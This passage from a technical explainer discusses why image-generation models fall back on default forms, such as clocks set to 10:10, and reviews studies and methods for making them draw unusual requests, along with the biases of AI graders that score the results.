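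The results held up under stricter scoring. When both readers' measurements had to meet tolerances of 2.5 minutes and 0.3 of an hour, the share of correct images on Magnific fell from 34% to 19% with digits, but only from 75% to 69% with the drawing. Many of the successes with digits were therefore approximate, while the drawing usually produced accurate hands. The repeat on Higgsfield gave 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. These figures are higher because Higgsfield lacks several of the weakest models; the same 12 models scored 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific.

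### What the drawing adds

A reference image is an easy remedy for anyone who can make one. It requires no training or access to the model's internal workings, and for a clock, a rough sketch or a few lines of code will do. It can also show whether a model is able to produce something that wording alone doesn't elicit. MAI Image 2.5 set all its clocks to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, and also when it gave the time in digits or in words. With the drawing, all nine of its images were correct, so the model was able to place the hands in those positions.

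The drawing already shows the hand angles for 2:35, and the model only has to copy them onto a photorealistic clock, so the result doesn't show that the model can work out the angles itself. One diagram worked for wristwatches, wall clocks and alarm clocks, which is some evidence of flexibility. But some dials also became flatter and more like the diagram, despite an instruction to use it only for the angles. Cazzaniga notes that this may explain part of the improvement, since a plain dial could be easier to draw correctly and easier for the AI readers to read.

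The experiment also always paired the drawing with the long verbal description, so it can't show whether digits and a drawing would work as well. Cazzaniga suggests testing that combination, a diagram without hands, and a reference in the same photographic style as the requested clock. The diagram without hands would be particularly useful because, if it also improved the results, the benefit would come partly from simplifying the dial rather than from showing the angles.

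These doubts matter less in practice. Someone who needs a picture of a watch at 2:35 should attach a sketch before spending an hour rewording the prompt. This is harder to do when the subject is difficult to sketch, and there is little evidence that sketches help in those cases.

### A strong default does not predict failure

The averages hide very large differences between models. On Higgsfield, each model made 18 images for every version of the request, with the following results:

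| Model | No time: dials at 10:10 (of 54) | Digits: images correct (of 18) | Words: images correct (of 18) | Words plus drawing: images correct (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 8 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 46 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Seedream 5 Flash | 48 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 33 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
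| Nano Banana 2 | 42 | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 43 | 3 | 2 | 7 of 17 |
| Flux.3 Image | 53 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Recraft V4.1 | 37 | 0 | 0 | not possible |

GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew the requested time correctly in every trial on both platforms, from text alone. Ordinary prompts are now enough with the best models, at least for the three times tested.

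The strength of a model's 10:10 default does not determine how well it draws a requested time. When the prompt gave no time, Seedream 5 Pro set 46 of its 54 dials to 10:10, yet it got all 18 images right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 set only 2 of its 54 dials to 10:10 without a requested time and got no images right with digits. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the number of dials at 10:10 without a requested time and the number of correct images with digits is about −0.1, which is negligible with so few models.

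The probability rule allows for both results. Seedream 5 Pro has a strong default, but digits overcome it completely. Ideogram 4.5 produced 17 correct images with the drawing, so it can produce the right hands, but neither digits nor words are enough to make it do so.

Cazzaniga classed every free dial that was not at 10:10 as "other time", so this category does not show whether Ideogram places the hands at random or has a different default position that is just as hard to shift. If the placement is random, Ideogram's failures would not be override failures. Cazzaniga released the readings of every dial, so anyone could check.

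Some models available only on Magnific were more extreme. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 put every dial at 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits, in words or not at all. Text about the time seems to have had no influence on the hands in these models, so even a weak default would have been enough to produce 10:10. If a strong default had merely outweighed the request, the request should still have succeeded now and then, but it never did in 18 images per model with a requested time, or 54 dials.

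With the drawing, MAI Image 2.5 got the time right in every image, but Flux.2 Pro did so in only 4 of 9 and Flux.2 Max in 3 of 9. Krea 2 got none right in any version. It may be unable to draw other times, or its reference feature may mostly transfer style and ignore geometry. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

### The right time in the date window

Before the main study, Cazzaniga ran a pilot with an earlier version of the digits prompt, once for each scene on all 52 models. In 18% of the readable images all three clocks were correct, and in 41% all three showed 10:10. In six images, the model wrote the requested time on the dial as text but left the hands at 10:10. Seedream 4 4K, for example, made three clocks with "2:35", "6:50" and "11:20" printed in their date windows and all their hands at 10:10.

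The characters clearly made it into those images, but the angles of the hands didn't match them. Cazzaniga takes this as a sign that the model understands the request but only weakly links a described arrangement to drawn geometry, and has a strong prior for the usual pose. "Understands" may be too generous, since a model can copy a string of characters without treating it as a time. The images do rule out the simplest explanation for those six failures, that the time in the prompt had no effect at all.

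The study has other limits. It used three target times, prompts in English and one style of diagram. The platforms may rewrite prompts before passing them on, and users can't see this, so a model's success with digits might be partly due to other software that expanded the request. On Higgsfield, Cazzaniga was able to turn rewriting off for Ideogram. With 9 or 18 images per version, a model's exact score means little, although the difference between none and all of them is hard to dismiss. No person has yet checked a random sample of the dials on which the AI readers agreed.

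The study also does not test where the default comes from. The advertising convention very likely contributes, but Cazzaniga had no access to the training pictures and calls the link a plausible hypothesis. Even counting how often those pictures show 10:10 would not account for the differences in the table above, which may also depend on the captions and on what each developer did after the main training run.

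### Giving a model angles instead of words

If text is a poor way to specify hand positions, developers could give the model another kind of input. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model.

They first tested four open models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1) with ordinary prompts. Each made 960 clocks, covering every quarter hour in 20 visual styles. A clock counted as correct only if both hands were within 6° of the target, which is one minute for the minute hand. This is far stricter than Cazzaniga's rule, so the percentages in the two studies are not comparable. All four models scored under 1% with each of three automatic clock readers.

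A clock stopped at a random minute would pass this test about 0.4% of the time, so the models did no better than chance. Their average error, between 88° and 92°, was also close to the 90° expected if the hands had no relation to the requested time, whether they pointed at random or always showed 10:10. The models' clocks showed some of both patterns. Güzelant and colleagues found that 10:10 was the most common readable time for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, at 34% and 26%. For two newer models, Flux.2 and Google's Nano Banana, 10:10 accounted for 48% and 47%, although the requested times varied.

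Their remedy replaces the written time with numbers that describe the hands. It works in several steps.

The software first converts the time into two angles with the formulas

hour angle = 360° × (h + m/60) / 12

minute angle = 360° × m / 60

where h is the hour, counted as 0 at twelve o'clock, and m is the minute. It then replaces each angle with its sine and cosine. For 2:35 this gives (0.976, 0.216) for the hour hand and (−0.5, −0.866) for the minute hand. The reason is that angles go in a circle and ordinary numbers don't. Hands at 359° and 1° are almost in the same place, but 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers. The sines and cosines of the two angles are nearly identical.

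Next, a small network turns these four numbers into two tokens. A token is a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word, which an image model represents as a long list of numbers. The new tokens have the same form but come from the angles. One goes into the prompt before "hour hand" and the other before "minute hand", where an adjective would be, and the text never states the time.

The model then has to learn what the tokens mean, so Güzelant and colleagues trained it on 10,406 pictures of clocks. A program drew each clock with known hand angles, and an image model then made the drawing look like a photograph while preserving its outlines. The pictures covered 712 of the 720 minutes on a 12-hour dial, with fewer around 10:10 than around the average time, whereas an advertising archive would have more. Training changed only the small network and some compact add-ons to Stable Diffusion.

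Even with separate tokens, the hour token might affect the wrong part of the picture. The software therefore restricted each token's influence to a box around the correct hand in 55% of the training examples, to a box around the whole clock in 30%, and not at all in the remaining 15%. The mixture matters because users do not supply boxes when they ask for a picture, and a tight box around a hand would reveal part of the answer.

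A second stage of training dealt with swapped hands. The model sometimes drew both angles correctly but put the hour hand where the minute hand belonged. For each training picture, the software made two versions of the prompt, one with the tokens in their proper places and one with them exchanged. It then compared how well the model could remove noise from the picture with each. The penalty was

penalty = −log σ(β × [gain with correct tokens − gain with swapped tokens])

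"Gain" is how much less error the model makes than a fixed reference version, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty shrinks as the model improves more with the correct tokens than with the swapped ones. The method is related to the preference training that Rapidata used for wine glasses, but it needs no judge because swapping the tokens always produces a wrong request.

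After both stages, the share of clocks with both hands within 6° rose from under 1% to between 63% and 78%, depending on which automatic reader scored them. Three people who read 100 of the clocks put it at 75%. Three complete training runs averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of almost 11 points. The results varied mainly because some runs swapped the hands more often than others, an error that the swap penalty reduced but did not eliminate.

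### More balanced pictures were not enough

Güzelant and colleagues ran a control that helps explain the original failure. They fine-tuned the same Stable Diffusion model with the request in ordinary text instead of angle tokens, and accuracy stayed between 0.2% and 0.7%. Accuracy was similar, at 0.3% to 0.8%, when they described the hands in words to the model without fine-tuning it, which agrees with Cazzaniga's result.

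Training on thousands of pictures with times spread around the dial did not help at all as long as the request came as text. The part of the model that processes text stayed frozen, and it may not represent "7:15" in a way that the rest of the model can turn into angles. This is the clearest evidence so far that text processing can be the bottleneck, and that the scarcity of other times in the training pictures is not the whole problem.

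Text can work for some models. GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst drew all the requested times from digits, though they are much newer and may process prompts quite differently. The fine-tuning result is also limited evidence against text, because 10,406 pictures is a small set compared with the original training.

The angle tokens don't fully explain the result either. When Güzelant and colleagues removed the restrictions on where the tokens could act, accuracy on one of the readers fell from 72% to 9%. When they kept everything else the same but entered the angles as plain numbers, without sines and cosines, it fell to 0.2%. That drop is larger than the jump in the numbers between 359° and 1° would lead us to expect, since most times are nowhere near that jump.

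The same researchers applied the method to fractions of round objects. When asked for a quarter of a pizza, ordinary models often return a whole pizza or a conventional slice. A fraction of a circle can also be expressed as an angle, since a quarter sector that starts at twelve o'clock ends at 90°. For this task, the team made 10,000 pictures by cutting sectors out of 32 kinds of round objects and placing them on various backgrounds.

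The four untrained models came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20% of the time. This is higher than the clock result but no better than chance, because two random fractions are that close about 19% of the time. The correlation between the requested and the drawn fraction was practically zero for all four. With angle tokens, 89.5% of the pictures came within 0.10. The figure was 88.8% for kinds of objects not in the training set, such as waffles, and 84.9% for fractions not in it. Plain numbers did almost as well on this task, at 85.7%, so the sines and cosines seem to matter much more for drawing two clock hands than for drawing one sector.

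The method gives the model identical numbers for a complete pizza and an empty plate, because 360° and 0° are the same point on the circle. The model therefore sometimes draws a thin slice when asked for a whole pizza, the one version that ordinary models draw easily. Adding the fraction itself as another input corrected this in the team's examples, but it made very small slices much too large.

Geometric tokens also need a new training set with exact measurements for each kind of request. Building one is feasible for angles, because a program can draw unlimited examples with known answers, but building one for a request such as a thorny dolphin would be much harder.

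### Reading clocks

AI models judged the clocks in both studies, so their ability to read clocks matters. The standard test is ClockBench, which the technologist Alek Safar introduced in September 2025. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes its 180 clock faces in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colorful backgrounds. Five people read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of 11 AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. For the weakest model it was about three hours, which is what random guessing would give on a 12-hour dial.

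The models could do the arithmetic. When a model read a clock correctly, it nearly always answered the follow-up questions too, such as what the time would be in another time zone. The models struggled to work out the position of the hands from the picture, and drawing a clock requires the reverse, turning hand positions into a picture. Safar suggests two causes that also came up in the discussion of captions: unusual clock faces are probably scarce in the training data, and the layout of a dial is hard to put into words.

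Scores then rose quickly. An undated leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page listed Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct first, with 39.4%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, scored 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for humans. Illingworth says models improved because a clock has a right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. This is plausible, but developers have not said how much clock training their models received, and general improvements in vision may also have helped.

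A model that scored 66.7% on Safar's clocks may still be an adequate judge of Cazzaniga's, because Safar designed many of the faces to be awkward, whereas Cazzaniga's prompts specified Arabic numerals, two distinct hands and a frontal or overhead view. Reporting where each hand points is also easier than working out a time. The readers' 96% agreement is reassuring, although two models could make the same mistakes. Readings were less consistent in Güzelant's study. For times that did not fall on a quarter hour, the angle method's accuracy was 78% when measured by a specialized clock reader, but 51% and 47% when measured by two general models. It is unclear whether the drawings or the readings were at fault, but with a strict tolerance of 6°, even a small misreading can change the result.

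### Clocks drawn in code

Language models can also draw a clock by writing a program that displays one. The artist Brian Moore built a website, AI World Clocks, that shows a new set of these clocks every minute. The prompt, which waxpancake quotes in *AI-Generated Analog Clocks*, is a request for the web code of an analog clock showing a given time, with an animated second hand on a white background. The site began with nine models and later had twelve.

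Moore had first tried an image generator. He told Popular Science, in *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, that he got "a lot of 10:10s" however specific his prompts were. The clocks drawn in code have different faults, such as numerals in the wrong place or outside the dial and, sometimes, hands detached from the clock. The article calls these clocks "beautiful disasters" and mentions no tendency toward ten past ten.

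When a model draws a clock in code, a simple formula turns the time into angles, so 2:35 is no harder to draw than 10:10. Advertising photographs of watches have no obvious way to affect the result. The layout can still go wrong, because a language model writing web code has to place a dozen numerals and three hands without seeing them. Moore's site limits each model to about 2,000 tokens, so its clocks are not the best these models could produce. Nobody seems to have published error rates for these clocks.

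The two approaches combine well. A short program can draw a plain dial with exact hands, and an image model can turn it into a convincing photograph. Cazzaniga's reference drawings worked this way, and Güzelant and colleagues made their training pictures in much the same way. An assistant that can both write code and generate images could draw the dial first and attach it to its own image request, without involving the user. A fixed, tested script would be safer for the dial than fresh code each time, given what happens on Moore's site.

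## Missing parts, reversed roles and odd combinations

Most unusual requests have no hand angles to measure, so a person has to judge each picture by eye. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has done this with the same set of requests since 2022. Ten come from Davis's *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts* (2022), a test of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and include a rabbit with four ears, a cat with human hands and a glass table top resting on open umbrellas. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) tried these on ChatGPT in November 2024, along with seven requests from a 2022 essay by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Davis (2025) repeated all 17 in July 2025 under the same title and added one. Davis generally gave ChatGPT three tries at each request and described the mistake after a wrong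 picture.

In November 2024 ChatGPT failed 11 of the 17. In July 2025 it failed four of those 11, plus the new one. Between the two tests OpenAI had replaced DALL-E 3 with the generator built into GPT-4o. These are some of the requests that ChatGPT failed in 2024:

| Request | July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Correct on the first try |
| Rabbit with human ears | Correct on the second try |
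| Violin with strings but no bridge | Correct on the first try |
| Violin with flat metal strips as strings | Correct on the third try |
| White bicycle with green wheels | Correct on the first try |
| Airplane with eagle's wings | Failed: ordinary wings as well as eagle's wings |
| White bicycle with no wheels | Failed: chain wrong |
| Coffee cup with many holes | Failed: coffee stays in the cup |
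| White bike with orange pedals | Failed: second pedal not visible |

The new request was for a bicycle with both pedals visible. ChatGPT first drew unusable pedals, and after a correction it drew only one pedal.

Of the five failures in 2025, only the airplane is clearly an override failure. Davis's last complaint about the wheelless bicycle was the chain. Taking off the back wheel leaves the chain hanging in a loop, which people seldom photograph, so the picture needed a second unusual detail that the prompt only implied. The coffee cup went wrong because the model added coffee by default. Davis pointed out in 2024 that he had never asked for coffee and that an empty cup with holes would have been fine. In 2025 ChatGPT correctly explained that the cup would leak and offered to draw one with a solid inner liner, but no liner was visible in the picture.

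By mid-2025, ChatGPT could usually change the number, kind or color of a part, but it still had trouble when one change affected how other parts fit together. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on 18 requests and one judge. Marcus and Davis (2024), in *Don’t Ride This Bike!*, warn against characterizing an AI system's errors from a few examples. There seems to be no rerun from 2026. The newest image test on Davis's own list, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, is the one from July 2025.

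### Leaving something out

In 2024, Davis asked ChatGPT for a picture of a violin with no bridge, the small piece of wood that holds the strings up. ChatGPT returned three almost identical violins, all with bridges. The language model correctly wrote in the second and third replies that the strings would lie flat against the body without a bridge, but the pictures still showed one.

Here the word "violin" brings in the unwanted bridge, because nearly every picture with "violin" in its caption shows one. So leaving the word "bridge" out of the prompt would not help, and the only word for removing that part is "no".

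A request for "a living room with no elephant" can fail for the opposite reason. Photographs of living rooms don't contain elephants, so the model's prior already favors the right picture, and mentioning an elephant makes one more likely to appear. Because captions rarely contain negations, a network trained on them has much more evidence that "elephant" goes with elephants than of how "no" changes the next word. Guidance can make this worse because it amplifies the prompt's influence on the image, and if "no" has little effect, much of that influence is toward including an elephant.

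The simplest remedy for the elephant is not to mention it. For the violin, many image generators accept a negative prompt, a separate description of what to avoid. The software puts it where the blank would go in the guidance formula:

guided estimate = estimate for "bridge" + w × (estimate for "violin" − estimate for "bridge")

When w is above 1, this pushes the picture away from whatever the network associates with "bridge". The method avoids the word "no", but it is crude because "bridge" on its own is more likely to suggest a river crossing.

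A prompt can also describe what the image should show instead of what it should leave out. People photograph bare bicycle frames, for instance to sell them, so "a bicycle frame" should work better than "a bicycle with no wheels". Davis's follow-up prompts in 2024 asked for a frame without success, but they also mentioned the wheels.

Adding a part, unlike removing one, requires no negation, but the model still has to override the usual number. In Davis's 2024 attempts to generate a rabbit with four ears, the ears got larger from picture to picture, but there were always two. He doubted that this was a coincidence. If he was right, the request affected the ears' size but not their number.

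### Who rides whom

An astronaut riding a horse was one of the best-known demonstrations of image generation in 2022. In *Image generation*, Marcus recalls that the reverse, a horse riding an astronaut, failed in all four attempts with Google's Imagen and all four with another model. Three years later he tried Imagen 4, which also failed all four times.

"An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words. The model's prior favors a person on a horse, and only the word order indicates that the horse should be on top. If the network encodes a horse, an astronaut and riding, but not who rides whom, both pictures fit the request equally well, and guidance does not push the image toward the reversed roles. A full wine glass is easier in this respect because the request contains an additional word, "full".

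Marcus suspected that developers might have trained newer models on his famous example, so he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It drew a tree growing out of the monkey, acknowledged the mistake and still could not correct it. When he asked Imagen 4 for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right, it put the watch on her left.

By April 2026 at least one model could draw a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026) reproduces a picture that another user made with ChatGPT Images 2.0, in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. This is harder than the original request because the model has to get all three relations right at once. But it is only one picture, and the original request had been a standard test for four years.

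Marcus argues that what matters is whether a system reliably interprets any prompt correctly, not whether a skilled user can coax a particular picture out of it. That is a fair objection to Google's claim of "deep language understanding" for the original Imagen. But a single success is still enough to show that the model can produce the scene.

### Settings that contradict the request

A request can also fail when it combines things that are compatible in reality but that the model associates with conflicting ideas. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone crying at Disneyland. The model associates Disneyland with happiness, which conflicts with crying.

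They call this a contextual contradiction. Concept A contradicts concept B in context if the model's prior ties A to a third concept, C, that conflicts with B. Models associate butterflies with flowers, which conflict with a beehive, so "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. They also associate dragons with fire, which conflicts with blowing water. *DCR* (2026) gives two more examples, a snowy beach and a rainbow at night.

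These requests are awkward because the prompt has to cancel C without mentioning it, and the user may not realize that C is there. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", Huberman and colleagues got a night scene with a moon. Their attention maps, which indicate how strongly each word influences each region of the picture, showed that "howling" influenced the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, and the picture showed her with a pen. The maps support this account but don't prove it, because they show where a word acts without showing what it contributes.

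### Starting from a common concept

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, proposed a remedy that needs no further training. It uses a language model to find a more common relative of the rare concept, then shows the image model both while the picture takes shape. One of their prompts describes a fight between a giant hairy scorpion and a snake, with glass cactuses all around them. With the usual 50 noise-removal steps, the method handles it like this:

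1. GPT-4o divides the prompt by object, into the scorpion, the snake and the cactuses. It marks the hairy scorpion and the glass cactuses as rare.
2. It keeps each unusual attribute and replaces the noun with one that suits it better. The hairy scorpion becomes a "hairy insect" and the cactuses become "plants made of glass".
3. It rates how much visual detail each rare concept needs, from 1 to 5. The scorpion gets 5, because hair is a fine texture, and the cactuses get 3. A higher rating keeps the substitute in use for longer.
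4. For about the first 20 steps, the image model alternates between the original prompt and a version with both substitutes.
5. For about the next 20 steps, it alternates between the original and a version in which only the scorpion is still an insect.
6. For the last 10 steps or so, it uses the original prompt alone.

Park and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why this should help. In it, a picture has two coordinates, one for the attribute and one for the object. Suppose furry frogs are centered at (0, 0) and furry dogs at (0, 10), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The network models furry dogs well. For furry frogs, it has the right center, but its uncertainty about the attribute is large, with a standard deviation of 20 in that direction.

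They then mix the two estimates, with a weight of 0.8 on the frog and 0.2 on the dog. The drawback is that the center moves 2 units toward the dog. But the standard deviation of the attribute falls from 20 to about 2.2, because even a small weight on the narrow estimate outweighs a very wide one. The estimate's distance from the distribution of real furry frogs, by a standard measure (2-Wasserstein), falls from 19 units to about 2.3.

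The calculation assumes that the network's predictions about furry frogs are uncertain but right on average. In an override failure, the network is more likely to be confidently wrong and draw a smooth frog. Mixing in a furry dog would still move the result toward fur, but the theorem does not establish how far.

To test the method, Park and colleagues built RareBench, a set of 320 prompts with 40 in each of eight categories. They compared plain Stable Diffusion 3.0 with the same model plus their method, and both GPT-4o and people scored how well the pictures matched the prompts, out of 100:

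| Category | Plain, scored by GPT-4o | With method, scored by GPT-4o | Plain, scored by people | With method, scored by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property ("a hairy frog") | 49.4 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.3 |
| Shape ("a banana-shaped apple") | 76.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Texture ("a tiger-striped lizard") | 53.1 | 81.9 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Action ("a yawning crab") | 71.9 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| Relation between objects | 51.2 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
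| Average of all eight | 61.5 | 75.7 | 67.0 | 73.7 |

The average gain is 14.2 points as judged by GPT-4o and 6.7 as judged by people. Both measures show an improvement, but the human figure is the better guide to its size. Relations between objects hardly improved, and using a more common noun doesn't specify which object goes on top.

Park and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, having GPT-4o paraphrase the single-object prompts to make them easier to draw. By GPT-4o's scores, paraphrasing raised plain Stable Diffusion from 49.4 to 64.4 on properties, well below the method's 89.4, and lowered its score on shapes. On actions, paraphrasing alone scored 85.6, higher than the method's 80.0.

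The successes also help explain the original failures. The image model was the same throughout, so it must have been able to draw a hairy frog before anyone substituted an animal. In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They increased the spread of the text's internal representation before the network combined it with the picture's, and rare meanings then appeared in the output.

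### A different prompt for each stage

Huberman and colleagues' method also uses substitutes, but it chooses them for their layout and uses them one after another. It relies on the order in which a diffusion model works. The early steps settle the layout and large shapes, which later steps cannot undo. Fine detail, such as fur or a face, is settled later.

Their example is "a lion is doing a handstand". Lions in photographs stand on four legs or lie down, so the pose is what the prior gets wrong, and the pose forms early. GPT-4o splits the request into three prompts:

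- Steps 1 to 4: "A man is doing a handstand in the park."
- Steps 5 and 6: the same prompt, except that the man now wears a lion costume.
- Steps 7 to 50: "A lion is doing a handstand in the park."

After four steps the picture is little more than a blurred upside-down body that could still become a man or a lion. The costume then adds the lion's outline and coloring without changing the pose. When the original prompt takes over, the handstand is already there and the model only has to fill in a lion.

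The choice of substitute matters. For the wolf and the bat at midday, starting with a dog and a bird produced a daytime scene in which the wolf and bat then appeared. When the researchers started with a rat instead of a bird, nothing in the early layout was flying, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings. Adding an object later without a substitute also works badly, because the model has already used the space. For example, a snowman added to a desert at step 5 came out small.

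GPT-4o gets 20 worked examples and has to explain the conflict before it proposes prompts. On the hardest benchmark, the full method scored 62.1, compared with 48.0 without the examples, 46.5 without the explanation and 44.3 for the image model alone. The exact timing matters less than the examples or the explanation. Shifting the boundaries by up to one step made almost no difference, and shifting them by up to two lowered the score to 58.5.

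Huberman and colleagues used three sets of prompts. Whoops! is an existing collection of 500 scenes that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard is their selection of 100 difficult ones, and ContraBench is a new set of 40 contextual contradictions. GPT-4o scored three pictures per prompt from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to run from 20 to 100:

| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
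| Flux.1 | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| Flux.1 with stage prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 with automatic negative prompts | 82.8 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 with Rare-to-Frequent | 83.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 with stage prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

A score of 62 is an average of about 3.1 out of 5, so even the improved pictures often fell short on the hard prompts. Negative prompts hardly helped, perhaps because the unwanted association is difficult to name in advance. Rare-to-Frequent did little better, unsurprisingly, since Park and colleagues designed it for object attributes rather than conflicts with a setting.

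Because automatic scores can miss subtle errors, Huberman and colleagues also asked 61 people to compare pairs of pictures for 24 of the prompts. Participants judged the picture made with stage prompts closer to the request in 81% of comparisons with plain Flux.1, 70% with plain Stable Diffusion and 75% with Rare-to-Frequent.

The method still failed on a white glove with six fingers, an upside-down bouquet in a vase and a cat's shadow facing the wrong way. Huberman and colleagues attribute these failures to the image model, which handles quantities and orientations poorly under any prompt. Stage prompts are therefore unlikely to produce a four-eared rabbit. They look more promising for reversed roles, because those depend partly on layout. For the horse and the astronaut, the first prompt might be "a man carrying a large animal on his shoulders".

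### The 2026 successors

Several groups have since tried to improve on Rare-to-Frequent, and they disagree about what is wrong with it.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, object to its timing. GPT-4o may rate the same prompt differently on different occasions, and the schedule is fixed before the picture exists. *ADAPT* instead measures the image model's attention to each word during generation and drops the substitute when that attention has settled below a threshold. It also changes how the two prompts combine. From the internal representation of the rare prompt, the method removes everything that points in the same direction as the common prompt:

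rare part = r − [(r · c) / |c|²] × c

Here r and c are the lists of numbers that represent the rare and common prompts, and r · c measures how far they overlap. Removing this overlap leaves what "hairy frog" has that "hairy animal" lacks. The method adds a controlled amount of this remainder to the common prompt's representation instead of alternating between the two prompts.

On RareBench, *ADAPT* averaged 83.1 against 75.7 for Rare-to-Frequent, with GPT-4o as the judge. The largest gain was on relations between objects, where the score rose from 58.8 to 75.0. The method is sensitive to its threshold. In one example, a value of 0.025 gave complete koalas, 0.02 gave none and 0.03 gave only their heads. A language model still picks the substitutes, so the method removes only part of the variation that Lee and colleagues complain about.

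In *RADIANCE*, Ni and colleagues instead criticize Rare-to-Frequent for never checking whether the picture is going wrong. Their method estimates the finished picture at every step and uses CLIP to compare it with two reference images, one of the ordinary object and one of the attribute. If the picture is becoming less like the attribute in the early steps, the method gives the attribute's reference image more influence and suppresses the object's with a negative weight. If the object is fading instead, the method swaps the weights.

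Ni and colleagues note that high similarity to both references can be a bad sign, since a picture of a bowl with a separate butterfly can score high on both. The best pictures had moderate, balanced scores. But the paper's basic rule takes effect only when a score falls, so it apparently would not correct a picture in which a separate bowl and butterfly were both becoming clearer.

The substitutes themselves are the problem for Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*. To draw a bearded apple, Rare-to-Frequent may begin with a bearded person, and human features then distort the apple. Their own method uses only the plain object for comparison:

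final estimate = guided estimate for "a hairy octopus" + s × (estimate for "a hairy octopus" − estimate for "an octopus")

Ordinary guidance compares the prompt with a blank one, so it strengthens "octopus" along with "hairy". The added term cancels what the two prompts share and strengthens only the contribution of "hairy", by an amount s. To keep the octopus from losing its shape, the method also supplies the outline of an ordinary octopus during some steps. That should help with textures but could get in the way when a user requests an unusual shape. If "hairy" makes no difference to the network's estimate, the method has nothing to strengthen.

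*DCR* instead relaxes the rare element in the prompt to find out what the model tends to draw, then removes the part of the guidance that pushes toward that result. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) modifies Rare-to-Frequent by moving gradually from a frequent prompt to the rare one through a series of prompts.

All of these methods need access to the model's internal steps, so they are of little use to someone typing into ChatGPT. A rough equivalent would be to ask for a man doing a handstand and then ask for an edit that turns him into a lion. When Park and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 3.0 finish the common picture before editing it, the results scored much worse than with alternating, because too much of the common picture survived. Recent models edit far better than Stable Diffusion 3.0.

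### Graders that report the usual version

GPT-4o supplied many of the scores above, but vision-language models have a known weakness with altered objects that resembles the failure they are supposed to detect.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.1% of the time, though they had made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. Across seven kinds of material, including logos, flags and chessboards, accuracy on the altered versions averaged 17%, and 76% of the answers would have been right for the familiar version.

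The main problem was that the models' answers did not reflect information their vision components had captured. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of those components, it counted the legs correctly 95% of the time. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognizing a familiar scene triggers the familiar answer. Asking the models to double-check made little difference.

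Newer models do better on an easier test, but they are still biased toward the usual number. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary object and a version with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four answers. They averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where guessing would give 25%. In 77% of their errors, they chose the usual number. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones.

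Missing parts were the hardest to notice. When the altered picture had fewer parts than usual, the models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it had more. So a violin without its bridge may be hard for a generator to draw and for a grader to recognize.

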